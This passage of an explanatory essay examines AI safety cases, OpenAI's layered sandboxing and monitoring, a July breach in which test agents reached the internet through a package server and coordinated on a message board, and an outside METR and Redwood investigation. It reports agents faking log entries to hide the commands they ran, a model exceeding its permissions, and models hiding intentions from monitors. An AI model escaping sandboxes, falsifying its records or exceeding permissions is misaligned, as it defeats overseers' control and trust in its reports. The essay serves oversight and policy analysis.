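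The guidelines do not cover deployment, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a process that does. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it to the public. At every stage, the company uses several layers of protection, including sandboxing, monitoring, alignment training and controls in the surrounding software. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during research, because it does not yet fully trust the model's alignment. Once a model has wider access, it relies more on alignment and software controls.

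Extra layers add much protection only if they seldom fail together, as with programs written by separate teams. A model that hides its intentions might defeat both the monitoring and the alignment tests. OpenAI recommends independent controls in its report on the July attack but has not published a measurement of how often its own layers fail together.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low. This rating is a judgement, though tests support it.

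Some of the companies' other claims are measurements.

| Claim | Basis | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Measured | How long staff take to give the order |
| OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July breach | Measured in hindsight | Whether it would detect a different kind of attack |
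| The software and instructions in OpenAI's products can make attacks on outside infrastructure over 100 times rarer | Measured in preliminary experiments | Whether the reduction holds in other situations |
| OpenAI's combined protections are sufficient at each stage | Judgement | What counts as sufficient |
| Misalignment risk from Opus 5.5 is low | Judgement | Whether the tests would have revealed a serious fault |

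The claim about monitoring is weaker than it looks because OpenAI already understood the attack when it made the comparison, and had used that knowledge to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an attack that the monitoring team had never seen.

### How a safety case can stop a release

The July breach shows how a safety case could have helped. A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would have needed a sub-claim that agents cannot reach the internet, and the package server would have been the obvious weak point. By late May, OpenAI had evidence that this sub-claim was false. If the tests had required a valid safety case, somebody would have had to deal with that evidence before the tests could continue. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance until after the attack.

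A safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developers, who must show that a release is safe enough before it goes ahead. Missing evidence therefore counts against the release, whereas normally a release goes ahead unless somebody finds a strong reason to stop it.

In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones and gathered "more evidence of alignment". It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI says only that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, so a formal safety case may not have stopped the release. But the decision shows that a company will sometimes delay a valuable product because the evidence for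 its safety is not good enough.

### Objections to safety cases

A safety case can be a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that it was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A developer whose model has done well in every test could easily make the same mistake.

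The lack of an agreed threshold makes this more likely, because a company under pressure can adjust its idea of acceptable risk to suit the model it wants to release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a partial remedy. Companies would follow common standards and have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards.

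It also needs a good measure of ability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Even an agreed measure of ability would determine only when a company must produce a safety case, not how much risk the case may accept.

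Self-assessment is another weakness. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the managers who review a safety case work for the company that wants to train the model. Giving each manager a veto helps, because one doubtful manager can stop a training run. It helps less if they all rely on the same information or feel pressure to keep up with competitors.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a more general objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, an essay from January 2025. A high-assurance case is an argument that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction is very low, for example below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. Greenblatt argues that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, researchers will not have had time to develop the methods such a case needs. He also expects that companies without a convincing case would carry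 on anyway to avoid falling behind. He therefore prefers less demanding measures that reduce the largest risks, even if they cannot make the total risk very low.

The events of 2026 support the first part of his argument. OpenAI regards a rigorous safety case as something to work towards, and none of its published evidence establishes a bound close to 0.25%.

A safety case can stop a release only if the company chooses to act on it, and the evidence on whether companies would continue regardless is mixed. OpenAI paused training more than once and says it lost some of its competitive position as a result. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and says no incident prompted the decision. But these delays lasted weeks, and the research Greenblatt has in mind could take many years. In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to stop development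 if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

### What outside auditors can check

Outside auditors could correct some of the weaknesses of self-assessment if they had enough access. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the most detailed example so far. Its three investigators, including Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and the contents of the message board, and they interviewed nine researchers.

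The investigators' records were enough to check many facts about the agents' behaviour. To find out whether the records were complete, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also found that about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked to show a different command from the one they had run. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot. Even so, a safety case that relies on an agent's records has to show that the agent cannot alter them.

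The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded several important questions, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well the new safeguards worked. A safety case for the next model would have to answer these questions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

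There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR reports that these agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and often accepted the attackers' own view of events. It found no case of the agents lying about what they had read, but cannot rule this out. As models produce longer records, human auditors will depend more on AI systems whose honesty is also in question.

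A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted to the online forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents, and suggested requiring this by law after serious incidents. METR depends on companies' goodwill. It says it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

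Laws may strengthen auditors' position. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and it empowers government bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach but concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane announced OpenAI's support for Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

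With the right access, an auditor could test some of the developers' current claims directly. The auditor could order OpenAI to stop a model and time how long it takes, or stage an unfamiliar attack and see whether the monitoring detects it. The auditor could also inspect a test network for routes to the internet, which might have revealed Anthropic's misconfiguration months earlier. But an auditor can't directly test a claim that misalignment risk is low, because there is no way to measure the risk itself. The auditor can only examine the reasons for the claim and look for contrary evidence.
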